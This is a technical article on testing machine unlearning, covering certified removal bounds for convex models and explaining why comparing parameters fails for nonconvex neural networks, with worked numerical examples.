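# Testing whether a model has forgotten data: adversarial examples from the removed data, and why comparing parameters fails for nonconvex models

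## What does it mean for a model to forget, and what would a perfect test compare?

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Deleting the examples from a database does not remove their influence, because training has already used them to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers (millions in a typical image classifier) that determine its outputs. The term dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* proposed a method for several kinds of simple model.

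Checking whether an unlearning method has worked is itself a research problem. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that if we can't reliably measure how much an example influenced a model, we also can't reliably measure how much of that influence remains after unlearning. In one family of tests, researchers give the model adversarial data related to the deleted examples and look at how the model handles it.

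### Who asks for deletion

The best-known reason to make a model forget data is privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers are working out how that right might apply to data encoded in a model's parameters. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) give everyday examples in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, including a woman who discovers that a language model is repeating her personal information and asks for it to be removed, and a guild of romance novelists that votes to withdraw all its members' books from a model's training data. They add that unlearning methods are not yet suitable for large-scale deployment.

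Bad data is the other main reason to make a model forget. Someone hired through a crowdsourcing site to label emails can deliberately mark harmless ones as spam, and Cao and Yang cite a case in which mislabeling 3% of the training data significantly weakened a spam detector. Training data that someone has altered to make the model learn something harmful is called poisoned data. An operator who finds it will want to remove its influence from the model as well as delete it from the files.

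A person with a privacy complaint wants no trace of their data left in the model, while an operator repairing a sabotaged model mostly wants the damage gone. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) leave poisoning out of *Machine Unlearning* because the privacy guarantee they aim for is far stricter than what repairing a poisoned model requires.

### The sets, the models and the price of retraining

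The forget set consists of the training examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set consists of the rest. The original model is trained on all the data. An unlearning method modifies the original model to produce the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It serves as the reference because it was never trained on the forget set.

Exact unlearning produces the same distribution of models as retraining (the text below explains why this is a distribution and not a single model). Approximate unlearning only comes close to that distribution. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of closeness. The unlearned model may have parameters close to those of a retrained model, or it may behave like one on inputs related to the forget set.

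Exact unlearning is easy for some models. A naive Bayes spam filter stores little more than counts, such as how many spam emails contain a given word. To forget one email, the operator subtracts 1 from every count it contributed to and recomputes the probabilities. This produces the same filter as retraining without that email. Cao and Yang applied this method to Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Forgetting one polluted sample took over a day by retraining and less than a second by subtraction. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) describes deletion methods for k-means clustering, which groups data points around moving centres. These methods were on average more than 100 times as efficient as retraining.

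A neural network has no such counts to subtract from. Training takes a small batch of examples, adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error on that batch, and repeats. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so an example used early on affects all the later steps, including those that use other examples.

Bourtoule and colleagues avoided this problem by changing how the model is trained. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, splits the training data into disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. The system adds each shard's data in slices and saves the model's parameters before adding each new slice. The models then vote on predictions. To delete an example, the system retrains only the model whose shard held it, starting from the last save before that example's slice was added.

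SISA is faster than full retraining, but how much faster depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, it handled 8 deletion requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-classification task, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) dropped by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data recovered much of that loss. Sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. In the worst case, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, the forget set includes data from every shard, and SISA takes as much computation as full retraining.

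This is why researchers are interested in approximate methods. Some methods fine-tune the original model on the retain set for a while, in the hope that it loses what it learned from the forget set. Others run training in reverse on the forget set, to increase the error instead of reducing it. These methods take little compute, but most come with no proof that they work, so the resulting model has to be tested.

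### Why the comparison is between distributions

Training is random, so two models trained on exactly the same data will differ. The parameters start from random values, the batches come in random order, and on parallel hardware even the order in which computations finish can vary. A difference between an unlearned model and one retrained without the removed data therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed. Bourtoule and colleagues add that matching parameters are not proof of forgetting either, since models trained on different data can end up with the same parameters.

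Cao and Yang handled randomness by counting unlearning as complete if the unlearned system agreed with any one of the systems that retraining might have produced. Under this definition, a method could search all the models that retraining might plausibly yield and always return the one most like the original, and that choice would carry information about the forget set. Bourtoule and colleagues ruled this out by requiring the distribution of models after unlearning to be identical to the distribution after retraining.

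The approximate version of this requirement is (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much any one person's record can affect a published result. Write U for the random unlearned model and R for the random retrained model. For every set T of possible models, both of these must hold:

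Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ

For any property of a model, the chance that unlearning produces a model with that property must be at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. For example, take ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, so that e^ε is about 1.65. Let T be the set of models that label one particular deleted photograph correctly with over 99% confidence, and suppose that 10% of retraining runs produce such a model. Then the share of unlearning runs that produce one must be between about 5.5% and 17.5%. If ε = δ = 0, the two chances must be equal for every T, which is exact unlearning.

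The same ε and δ also limit how well any tester can distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) shows that a tester's advantage is at most 1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). The advantage is the rate at which the tester correctly flags unlearned models minus the rate at which it wrongly flags retrained ones. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.25. If a coin toss decides which kind of model the tester sees, the tester will guess right at most about 63% of the time.

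Guo and colleagues' definition requires the bound to hold for every dataset and every removed example. Triantafillou and colleagues' definition requires it only for one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set, which is weaker but can be estimated by experiment.

A perfect test would run training followed by unlearning many times, run retraining many times, and compare the two sets of models on every possible property. Nobody can do this for a large network. It would take many times the computation of the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, and the models would have to be compared in a space with millions of dimensions. When Triantafillou and colleagues organised a public unlearning competition in 2023, they trained many models of each kind but compared only one number per deleted example, derived from the model's confidence in the correct label.

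Such shortcuts can disprove exact unlearning but cannot prove it. If two distributions of models are identical, anything computed from the models also has the same distribution, including their answers to strange inputs. A clear difference in behaviour, measured over enough runs, therefore shows that the unlearning was not exact. Finding no difference on one set of inputs does not rule out a difference on others.

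### Loss, attacks and two kinds of adversarial data

The loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the correct labels, and training adjusts the parameters to make it small. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The graph is then shaped like a bowl, and if no small step from a point leads downhill, no other point is lower. Guo and colleagues use linear classifiers and add a penalty on large parameters, so there is exactly one lowest point.

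Neural networks have a nonconvex loss with many separate minima, and the random start and batch order help decide which one training reaches. But according to *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), most unlearning algorithms with a certified (ε, δ) guarantee need a convex loss or a unique minimum, and only a handful cover genuinely nonconvex losses.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by no more than a radius τ, so as to change a model's prediction or to test it. Two standard attacks produce such inputs:

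- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), works out for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss, then shifts all pixels at once by the same small amount: x′ = x + τ · sign(∇ₓ loss). One network in their experiments misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.
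- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, whenever a step leads too far, pulls the image back to within τ of the original. An early version of the idea, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), gave better results than the single step.

"Adversarial data from the forget set" can now mean two different things, and the literature on unlearning uses both.

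The forget set might be one person's photographs, which a model was trained on and then unlearned. A tester makes slightly perturbed copies of the photographs, which no model has trained on, and checks whether the unlearned model still recognises the copies more often than a model retrained without the photographs would.

In the other sense, the forget set was already adversarial before anyone asked to remove it. It may be poisoned data that an attacker inserted, or adversarial examples that the developer added, with correct labels, to make the model harder to fool. The test measures whether the data still affects the model, by checking whether the harm from poisoned data persists or how removing the developer's examples changes the model's resistance to attack. A method can do well on perturbed copies of ordinary photographs and still leave a poisoning attack working, so results from one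 kind of test should not replace results from the other.

### Why zero is the wrong target

In both senses, the standard is what retraining without the removed data would have produced. Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that a model classifies correctly. It need not fall to zero when a model has forgotten those examples, because a retrained model would often still classify some of them correctly.

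A model can correctly classify images it was never trained on, as an experiment in *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) shows. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the forget set was half of the aeroplane training images. The original model classified all of these images correctly. The model retrained without them still classified about 90.5% correctly, because it had learned what aeroplanes look like from the other half. This was close to its 93.3% accuracy on new test images in general.

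So the right target for forget accuracy in this case is about 90%. An unlearned model that scored zero would differ from the retrained model on about 90% of the deleted images. To score that low, it would have to lose some of its general ability to recognise aeroplanes or misclassify only those photographs. Anyone who noticed that a classifier failed only on these aeroplanes could guess which images had been deleted, which defeats the purpose of a privacy request. This is one form of over-unlearning, which means forgetting more than retraining would produce.

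If the forget set had contained every aeroplane, a retrained model would have had no examples to learn the label from, so its forget accuracy, and therefore the target, would be at or near zero. The target depends on what a model can learn from the retain set. Without a retrained model, or a good estimate of how one would behave, we cannot tell whether a forget accuracy of 90%, 50% or 0% means success or failure.

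## When can forgetting be checked in the parameters?

To measure how far an unlearned model is from the retrained one, a tester would normally have to retrain. If the loss is strongly convex, the tester can instead compute an upper limit on that distance using only the unlearned model and the retain set.

### A bound that needs no retraining

A convex loss can have a flat bottom, where many different models share the lowest loss. Strong convexity rules this out by requiring the loss to curve upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount μ > 0, the strong-convexity constant. Adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖² on the parameters w makes any convex loss strongly convex, and most work on certified unlearning gets its μ this way. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, and training to convergence reaches it regardless of the random start and batch order, so the distribution of retrained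 models is a single point.

Write F for the loss on the retain set, w for the parameters of the unlearned model and v for those of the retrained model, which sit at the minimum of F. The gradient ∇F(w) lists the slope of F at w for each parameter. Strong convexity means that

(∇F(w) − ∇F(v)) · (w − v) ≥ μ‖w − v‖²

All slopes are zero at a minimum, so ∇F(v) drops out:

∇F(w) · (w − v) ≥ μ‖w − v‖²

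A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

‖∇F(w)‖ · ‖w − v‖ ≥ μ‖w − v‖²

Dividing both sides by μ‖w − v‖ gives the bound:

‖w − v‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ / μ

The right-hand side doesn't contain v, so the tester needs one pass over the retain set to compute the gradient, and already knows μ from the penalty. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, use the bound as a stopping rule, updating the model until the gradient is at most μ times the distance they will tolerate. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) applies the same reasoning to requests that correct part of an example instead of deleting all of it.

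For example, suppose a model is a single number w, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 by least squares, with a loss of ½(w − x)² for each data point x. The minimum is the mean, 4. After 10 is removed, the gradient of the retain loss is (w − 1) + (w − 2) + (w − 3) = 3w − 6, which equals 6 at w = 4, and the curvature is 3 everywhere. So the original model is at most 6/3 = 2 away from the retrained one. Retraining would give 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3, so the true distance is also 2. If an unlearning method moved w to 2.5, the gradient there would be 1.5 and the bound 0.5, which is again the true distance.

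With more parameters, the bound can be much larger than the true distance, because μ is the smallest curvature in any direction. Suppose F curves by 3 in one direction and by 300 in another. If the gradient is 6 along the steeper direction, w is 0.02 from the minimum, but the bound is 6/3 = 2. A small bound therefore proves that the model is close to the retrained one, but the model may also be close when the bound is large.

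A small distance from the retrained model after unlearning is informative only when compared with the distance before unlearning. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, bound the distance between the original and retrained models by the removed share of the data, divided by μ, times a measure of how badly the retrained model predicts the removed data. If the fourth number in the example had been 2 instead of 10, removing it would not have moved the mean. Guo and colleagues saw the same effect in a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s. Removing oddly shaped digits required the largest parameter changes, and removing typical ones required the smallest.

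### Newton steps

The gradient can also be used to move the parameters toward the retrained ones. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature and subtracts the result, so the new parameters are w − H⁻¹∇F(w), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F. In the example, this gives 4 − 6/3 = 2, the retrained answer, in one step.

One step of the Newton method reaches the minimum exactly for every squared-error loss, because the curvature is the same everywhere. For this reason, *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) calls an accuracy comparison of the method on that loss obsolete. In logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, the curvature changes with the parameters, so one step lands near the minimum but not on it. According to *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026), if the starting point is close enough, the error after each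 further step is at most a constant times the square of the previous error. If the constant were 1, an error of 0.1 would fall to at most 0.01 and then to at most 0.0001.

### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues used this step to build a removal method with a proven guarantee. Their original model is a linear classifier at the minimum of the loss on all the data, where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. The retain gradient at that point is therefore the removed example's gradient with the sign reversed. In the mean example, the removed number's gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and the gradients of the other three numbers sum to +6. Using the removed example's gradient saves a pass over the data. The update is w + H⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the removed example's gradient, including its share of the penalty.

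The gradient residual is the retain gradient that remains after the step. Guo and colleagues prove that its length is at most 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples, λ sets the strength of the penalty, C limits the gradient of any one example and γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.01, the residual is at most 1. Since μ = λ(n − 1) = 100, the new model's parameters are within 0.01 of the retrained model's.

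A model can be very close to the retrained one and still reveal the removed example. Guo and colleagues describe a linear regression in which each feature is non-zero in only one training example. With a penalty on large weights, retraining without that example sets the feature's weight to exactly zero. If a removal method leaves a tiny non-zero weight instead, the model nearly matches the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was in the training data.

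Their remedy is random noise. Before the original training, the developer adds a term b · w to the training loss, where b is a random vector that the developer keeps secret. If removal leaves a residual u, the resulting parameters exactly minimize the retain loss with noise b − u instead of b. Someone who sees only the parameters cannot tell whether they came from an imperfect removal under b or from full retraining under b − u. If the noise is large compared with u, both draws are almost equally likely, and the (ε, δ) guarantee follows. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the limit on the residual.

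Each removal adds a limit on its residual to a running total, and the system retrains from scratch when the total exceeds what the noise can hide. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) show in *Hard to Forget* that attackers can craft training data whose removal pushes the total past this threshold and forces retraining. The worst-case formula above would also reach the threshold quickly, so Guo and colleagues compute a limit from the actual data. In their experiments, this limit was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst case, though still well above the true residual.

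For a model that tells 3s from 8s, one removal took 0.04 seconds and retraining took 15.6 seconds. A second test used a million photographs of scenes. A network trained on other, public images turned each photograph into a list of features, and a linear classifier used those features. This model could handle over 10,000 removals before retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for a model without the noise.

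The guarantee holds under these assumptions:

- The model is linear in its inputs, or in features from a network that the removed data did not help to train. (Guo and colleagues also allow a feature network trained with differential privacy, whose ε and δ then add to those of the removal.)
- The loss is convex and differentiable, with a penalty that makes it strongly convex.
- Feature vectors have length at most 1, no single example has a gradient above C, and the curvature changes at a limited rate.
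- Training reached the exact minimum. A slightly inexact one adds a small error term.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose training in the mean example stops early, at 4.3 instead of 4. The removed number's gradient is then 4.3 − 10 = −5.7, and the update gives 4.3 − 5.7/3 = 2.4, which misses the retrained answer by 0.4. The shortcut fails because the gradients at 4.3 don't sum to zero. The bound still holds because the retain gradient at 2.4 is 1.2, and 1.2/3 = 0.4, which matches the actual error.

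In *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) measured the effect on a linear model that predicts depth in indoor photographs from fixed image features. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate had an ε of about 4,000, which is no guarantee at all because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^ε. The certificate became competitive only after about 5,000 steps, near convergence. They also point out that gradient-based training doesn't end at the exact minimum. A tester who wants to bound the distance to a real retraining run therefore has to allow for that run's leftover gradient too. If the length of that gradient is at most g, the distance is at most (‖∇F(w)‖ + g)/μ.

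### Many parameters, many requests

Researchers disagree about how many Newton steps a certificate needs. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied models with about as many parameters as training examples. They concluded that two steps suffice but one does not, even for removing a single example, because the noise needed to hide the error remaining after one step would damage the predictions too much. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) argues that the second step is needed only because of how Zou and colleagues define the certificate, and that one step with Gaussian noise suffices under a better-suited definition. The two papers agree on the bound on the distance but disagree about how much noise a given remaining error requires.

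Real systems get deletion requests one after another, and each update starts from the errors of the last. In *Descent-to-Delete*, Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) distinguish between requiring everything the operator stores to look like the result of retraining and requiring this only of the published output. The choice affects how much computation each deletion takes. Shang and colleagues find that if the operator may keep a private, noise-free copy of the model, one Newton step per deletion is enough to certify each published model, and two steps are enough to certify the whole published sequence. Without a private copy, two steps are enough for each model and three for the sequence. These results assume normally distributed features and a strongly convex loss.

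Shang and colleagues also ran the gradient check on logistic regression with 1,200 examples and 300 parameters. In each of ten runs, they deleted 300 examples one by one and required each model to come within 1/1200 of the retrained one before they added noise. Under the strictest of the four requirements, 14 of the 3,000 deletions still failed the check after three Newton steps, and the system kept optimising until those models passed. Detecting these failures did not require retraining a model for comparison.

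### MUter and adversarially trained models

To train a classifier on adversarial examples, a developer uses an attack such as PGD to search for the perturbation within τ that most raises the loss on each training image, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. In *MUter*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2023) study how to remove an image from a model trained this way.

An ordinary Newton step goes wrong here because the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. When the parameters move, the perturbations of all the remaining images move as well, and this changes the gradient a second time. Liu and colleagues therefore split the curvature into two parts. The direct Hessian measures how the gradient changes with the parameters while the perturbations stay fixed. The indirect Hessian accounts for the perturbations' response. With δ now standing for a perturbation,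 the total is

∂_ww − ∂_wδ (∂_δδ)⁻¹ ∂_δw

where each ∂ is a matrix of second derivatives of the loss. MUter takes a Newton step with this total, while the earlier methods they compare it with use only the direct part or an approximation to it.

Adding an adversary to the mean example shows the difference. For each number x, the adversary chooses δ to maximise ½(w − x)² + wδ − ½δ², where the last term penalises large perturbations and replaces a hard limit. The worst δ always equals w. The best w is now 2 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and 1 without the 10. At w = 2 the retain gradient is 6. The direct curvature is 3, so a step that ignores the adversary's response goes from 2 to 0 and overshoots. The total curvature is 6, which gives a step from 2 to 1. Real attacks have a hard limit, and the worst perturbation often lies on the edge of the allowed region, where the total curvature formula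 can be wrong about how the perturbation changes with w.

Liu and colleagues measure effectiveness as the distance between the parameters of the unlearned model and those of a model they retrained for the comparison. MUter came closer to the retrained model than six other methods did, on linear models and a neural network. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the aeroplane experiment, one removal from the network took 3.81 seconds, while retraining took 5,224 seconds. The removal time excludes computing the Hessian over the full training set, which MUter does beforehand. Ten removals took 37.57 seconds. At that rate, removing about 1,400 images one at a time would take as long as retraining once.

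Liu and colleagues had trained the network, a large image classifier, on a different dataset and then frozen every layer except the last. They trained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, and all removal requests concerned CIFAR-10 images. The parameter distance is meaningful here because the frozen layers turn an image into the same features in the unlearned and the retrained model, so each weight in the last layer has the same role in both. For any fixed perturbation, the usual classification loss is convex in those weights. The worst-case loss over perturbations is also convex, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. With a penalty on large weights, the minimum is also unique. The experiment is therefore much closer to Guo and colleagues' linear classifier on fixed features than to unlearning in a whole network, whose loss can have many minima.

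A small distance still does not certify forgetting, as the regression with the tell-tale weight showed, and MUter's theorem guarantees only that the retain gradient is approximately zero, with no ε or δ. Liu and colleagues also report a robustness score, the model's accuracy on perturbed test images, on which MUter again stayed closest to retraining. A high score means the model still resists attacks after the removal, which is a matter of downstream utility. The test includes none of the removed images, so the score provides no direct evidence about whether the model has forgotten them.

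## Why does the parameter check fail for nonconvex models?

MUter's parameter comparison made sense because only the last layer differed between the two networks. Training usually adjusts all the layers, and the loss is then nonconvex. A tester who wants to compare parameters faces four separate obstacles:

- Two networks can compute the same function with different parameters.
- A retain gradient of zero no longer shows that a model is close to the retrained one.
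- Retraining with another random seed (the number that fixes the starting parameters and the batch order) gives another model, so there is no single point to measure from.
- Comparing the whole distribution of unlearned models with that of retrained models takes far more retraining than anyone can afford.

### Same function, different parameters

A hidden unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. The most common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a network with one input x and two hidden units:

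f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x)

The first unit has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second has −1 and 3, so the parameters are (1, 2, −1, 3). Swapping the units gives (−1, 3, 1, 2). The outputs stay the same because the order of a sum doesn't matter, but the parameters have moved by √(2² + 1² + 2² + 1²) = √10, or about 3.2. That is large compared with the length of the original parameter vector, which is √15, or about 3.9.

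This symmetry makes the loss nonconvex. A convex loss is never higher at the midpoint between two parameter settings than at both ends. Here the midpoint is (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5), and a network with these parameters outputs 0 for every x. If f fits the training data well, this network fits them badly, so the loss is higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

ReLU units can also be rescaled. Multiplying a unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves its contribution unchanged, since relu(10x) = 10·relu(x). For the first unit, this turns (1, 2) into (10, 0.2) and moves the parameters by about 9.2. Any positive factor works, so two networks that compute the same function can have parameters arbitrarily far apart. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formulas for reordering and rescaling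 in a network with one hidden layer. Reordering works with any activation function, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), while continuous rescaling fails for smooth S-shaped ones such as tanh.

The number of duplicates is enormous. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts 10^3,498 reorderings for a three-layer network with 512 units per layer, and 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys other kinds of duplicate. In the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, multiplying one set of weights by any invertible matrix leaves the output unchanged if another set is multiplied by a matching inverse. Some ReLU networks also have duplicates that neither reordering nor rescaling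 explains. For example, a single unit relu(ax + b) outputs 0 for every input when a = 0 and b is either 0 or −1. A tester therefore can't always fix the parameter check by correcting for a known list of symmetries.

### A zero gradient at the wrong minimum

The bound ‖∇F(w)‖/μ on the distance to the retrained model relies on strong convexity. Suppose instead that a model is a single number w with the retain loss

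F(w) = (w² − 1)²

This loss is 0 at w = 1 and w = −1 and rises to 1 between them. The forget data adds the term −2w, which decreases as w increases.

On all the data, the slope of the loss is 4w³ − 4w − 2, which is zero only near w = 1.19, so training in small steps ends there from any starting point. To unlearn, an operator fine-tunes this original model on the retain loss, F. The slope of F there is 2, so w decreases until it reaches 1, where the slope is zero and the retain loss is at its minimum.

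Retraining without the forget data starts from a random w that is equally likely to be positive or negative. A positive start leads to w = 1 and a negative start to w = −1, so half of the retrained models are 2 away from the unlearned model, which is at w = 1. A tester who divides the gradient at w = 1 by the curvature there gets 0/8 = 0 and would wrongly conclude that the unlearned model matches the retrained one exactly.

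The unlearned model always ends at 1, because the forget data pulled w to the positive side and fine-tuning in small steps can't move it over the hump. Retraining ends at −1 half the time, which unlearning never does, so under the (ε, δ) definition δ must be at least 0.5, however large ε is. Checking w or the gradient at w = 1 can't detect this difference, because either process can produce a model at 1. Behaviour on the forget data does differ on average, since the forget term −2w is always −2 after unlearning but averages 0 after retraining.

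A penalty on large parameters can restore convexity, but it can also make the model fit the retained data worse. Adding 2w² turns the retain loss into w⁴ + 1, which has a single minimum at w = 0. That model is easy to check, but w = 0 is a local maximum of the original retain loss.

Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, point out that the original model then already minimises the retain loss, so it passes a gradient check before any unlearning. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the retain data requires a = 1 while the forget data requires b = 5. The original model is (1, 5). The retain loss, ½(a − 1)², has zero gradient there, but retraining from (0, 0) would give (1, 0), which is 5 away. The bound fails even though this loss is convex, because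 the loss is flat in the direction of b, so μ = 0.

Block and colleagues prove that if the original model fits all the data exactly, an unlearning step based on loss gradients at that point only adds whatever random noise the method includes. In practice the gradients are small but not zero, because the usual classification loss shrinks as a model becomes more confident but never reaches zero. To address the problem, Block and colleagues define the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set, for example the one with the smallest weights. In the two-weight example, this is (1, 0). A suitable measure of simplicity makes the target unique, but a deep network retrained in the ordinary way won't necessarily reach it.

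### Every retraining gives a different reference

A tester could retrain the model once and measure the distance to the retrained model directly. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, did this with face classifiers, using 17,534 photographs of 105 celebrities. They removed all the training photographs of one person at a time, for five people, and repeated everything with ten seeds. The retrained models never recognised the removed person in new photographs, so the target accuracy on those photographs was 0%.

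One of their networks, ResNet18, started from random weights. All six unlearning methods left it at a parameter distance of 31.5 to 32.3 from the retrained model, but its accuracy on the removed person ranged from 0% to 89%. Fine-tuning on the retain set came closest, but the network still recognised the person 29% of the time. Fine-tuning on the forget photographs with random labels ended slightly farther away, at 32.0, and reduced that accuracy to 0%. The original and retrained models in each comparison used the same seed, so different starting weights don't explain the distance. Removing photographs changes the batches, and small differences can grow over many training steps.

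The other network, a vision transformer, started from pretrained weights. Its distances varied more, from 34 to 105, but they ranked the models wrongly on forgetting. The closest unlearned model still recognised the removed person in 18% of the photographs, and the farthest in only 0.03%. Distance was a better guide to how much accuracy the models lost on the other people. The three methods that ended more than 60 away lost between 2.4 and 22.7 points, and the three closer ones lost less than one point.

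Behaviour also depends on the seed. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every resulting model. One of the methods, selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. Their corrected version always gives the same result from the same original model, so repeating it on one model shows no variation. Across original models, however, its accuracy on the forget set had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. To estimate the average accuracy with a 95% confidence interval half a point wide, a tester would need about 28,000 original models, which would take about 435 days of computing at the study's average training time. The number of models needed varied widely with the class removed,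 and for the random-labels method one was enough.

Lanyon and colleagues also found that accuracy typically varied less across original models for retrained models than for unlearned models. This favours behavioural tests, because retrained models can have very different parameters but similar accuracy.

The order of the training data also affects the result of unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the datasets. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in school mathematics problems differed by over 20 percentage points between orders. For linear models, they prove that running training in reverse on the forget set amplifies differences between two models at every step, in the directions that affect predictions on the forget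 set. If each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, a difference of 0.1 grows to about 11.7 after 50 steps, so the two models can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

Giving each training order its own retrained reference doesn't solve the problem. The distance between the models grows while the distance between the two references stays fixed, so after enough steps at least one model won't match its own reference. The result covers methods that use only gradients on the forget set. Methods that also use the retain set may avoid the problem.

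Parameter distance is predictable, at least within a fixed setup. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) describes an error estimate that correlated with the measured distance to a retrained model as training length varied, with coefficients of 0.93 and 0.97. These correlations don't show that the distance measures forgetting, which is the assumption that the face-recognition results call into question.

### Aligning the networks first

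One could address the problem of reordered units by putting the hidden units of one network into the order that best matches the other before comparing them. In the two-unit example, this reduces the distance from √10 to 0. Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways of aligning real networks, the fastest of which takes seconds.

Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to merge networks, so they tested alignment by measuring how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of parameters. This rise is called the loss barrier. For two wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, the barrier disappeared after alignment. They argue that, apart from reordering, the solutions that training finds often lie in nearly a single basin. If so, retrained networks would all lie in one roughly bowl-shaped region after alignment, and comparing their parameters could be informative.

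The distances are less encouraging. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, aligned pairs of networks that differed only in their seed:

| Network | Training images | Distance before alignment | Distance after alignment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% |
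| Fully connected | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% |
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% |

So at least about 80% of the distance remained, even though the loss barriers were low. Ito and colleagues explain that alignment mainly matches the few directions in each layer that most affect the output. The other directions can stay different without raising the loss much. A better ordering may exist, since the algorithms only approximate the best one. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best ordering is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so no efficient algorithm can always find it if P ≠ NP, as is conjectured.

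If a tester measures the loss barrier instead of the distance, a low barrier is only weak evidence about the forget set. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on separate parts of CIFAR-100 with very different mixes of classes. They aligned the networks, averaged their parameters, and got a network with a lower test loss than either. If networks with such different training data merge this well, the original model and a retrained one might too, even though only the original was trained on the forget set.

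Barriers also depend heavily on network size. Ainsworth and colleagues didn't find barrier-free paths between networks of ordinary width, and alignment reduced the barrier on ImageNet by only 67%. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening networks can remove the barrier without reordering their units, if the models' confidence is suitably adjusted. A barrier-free path therefore doesn't show that alignment has found matching units.

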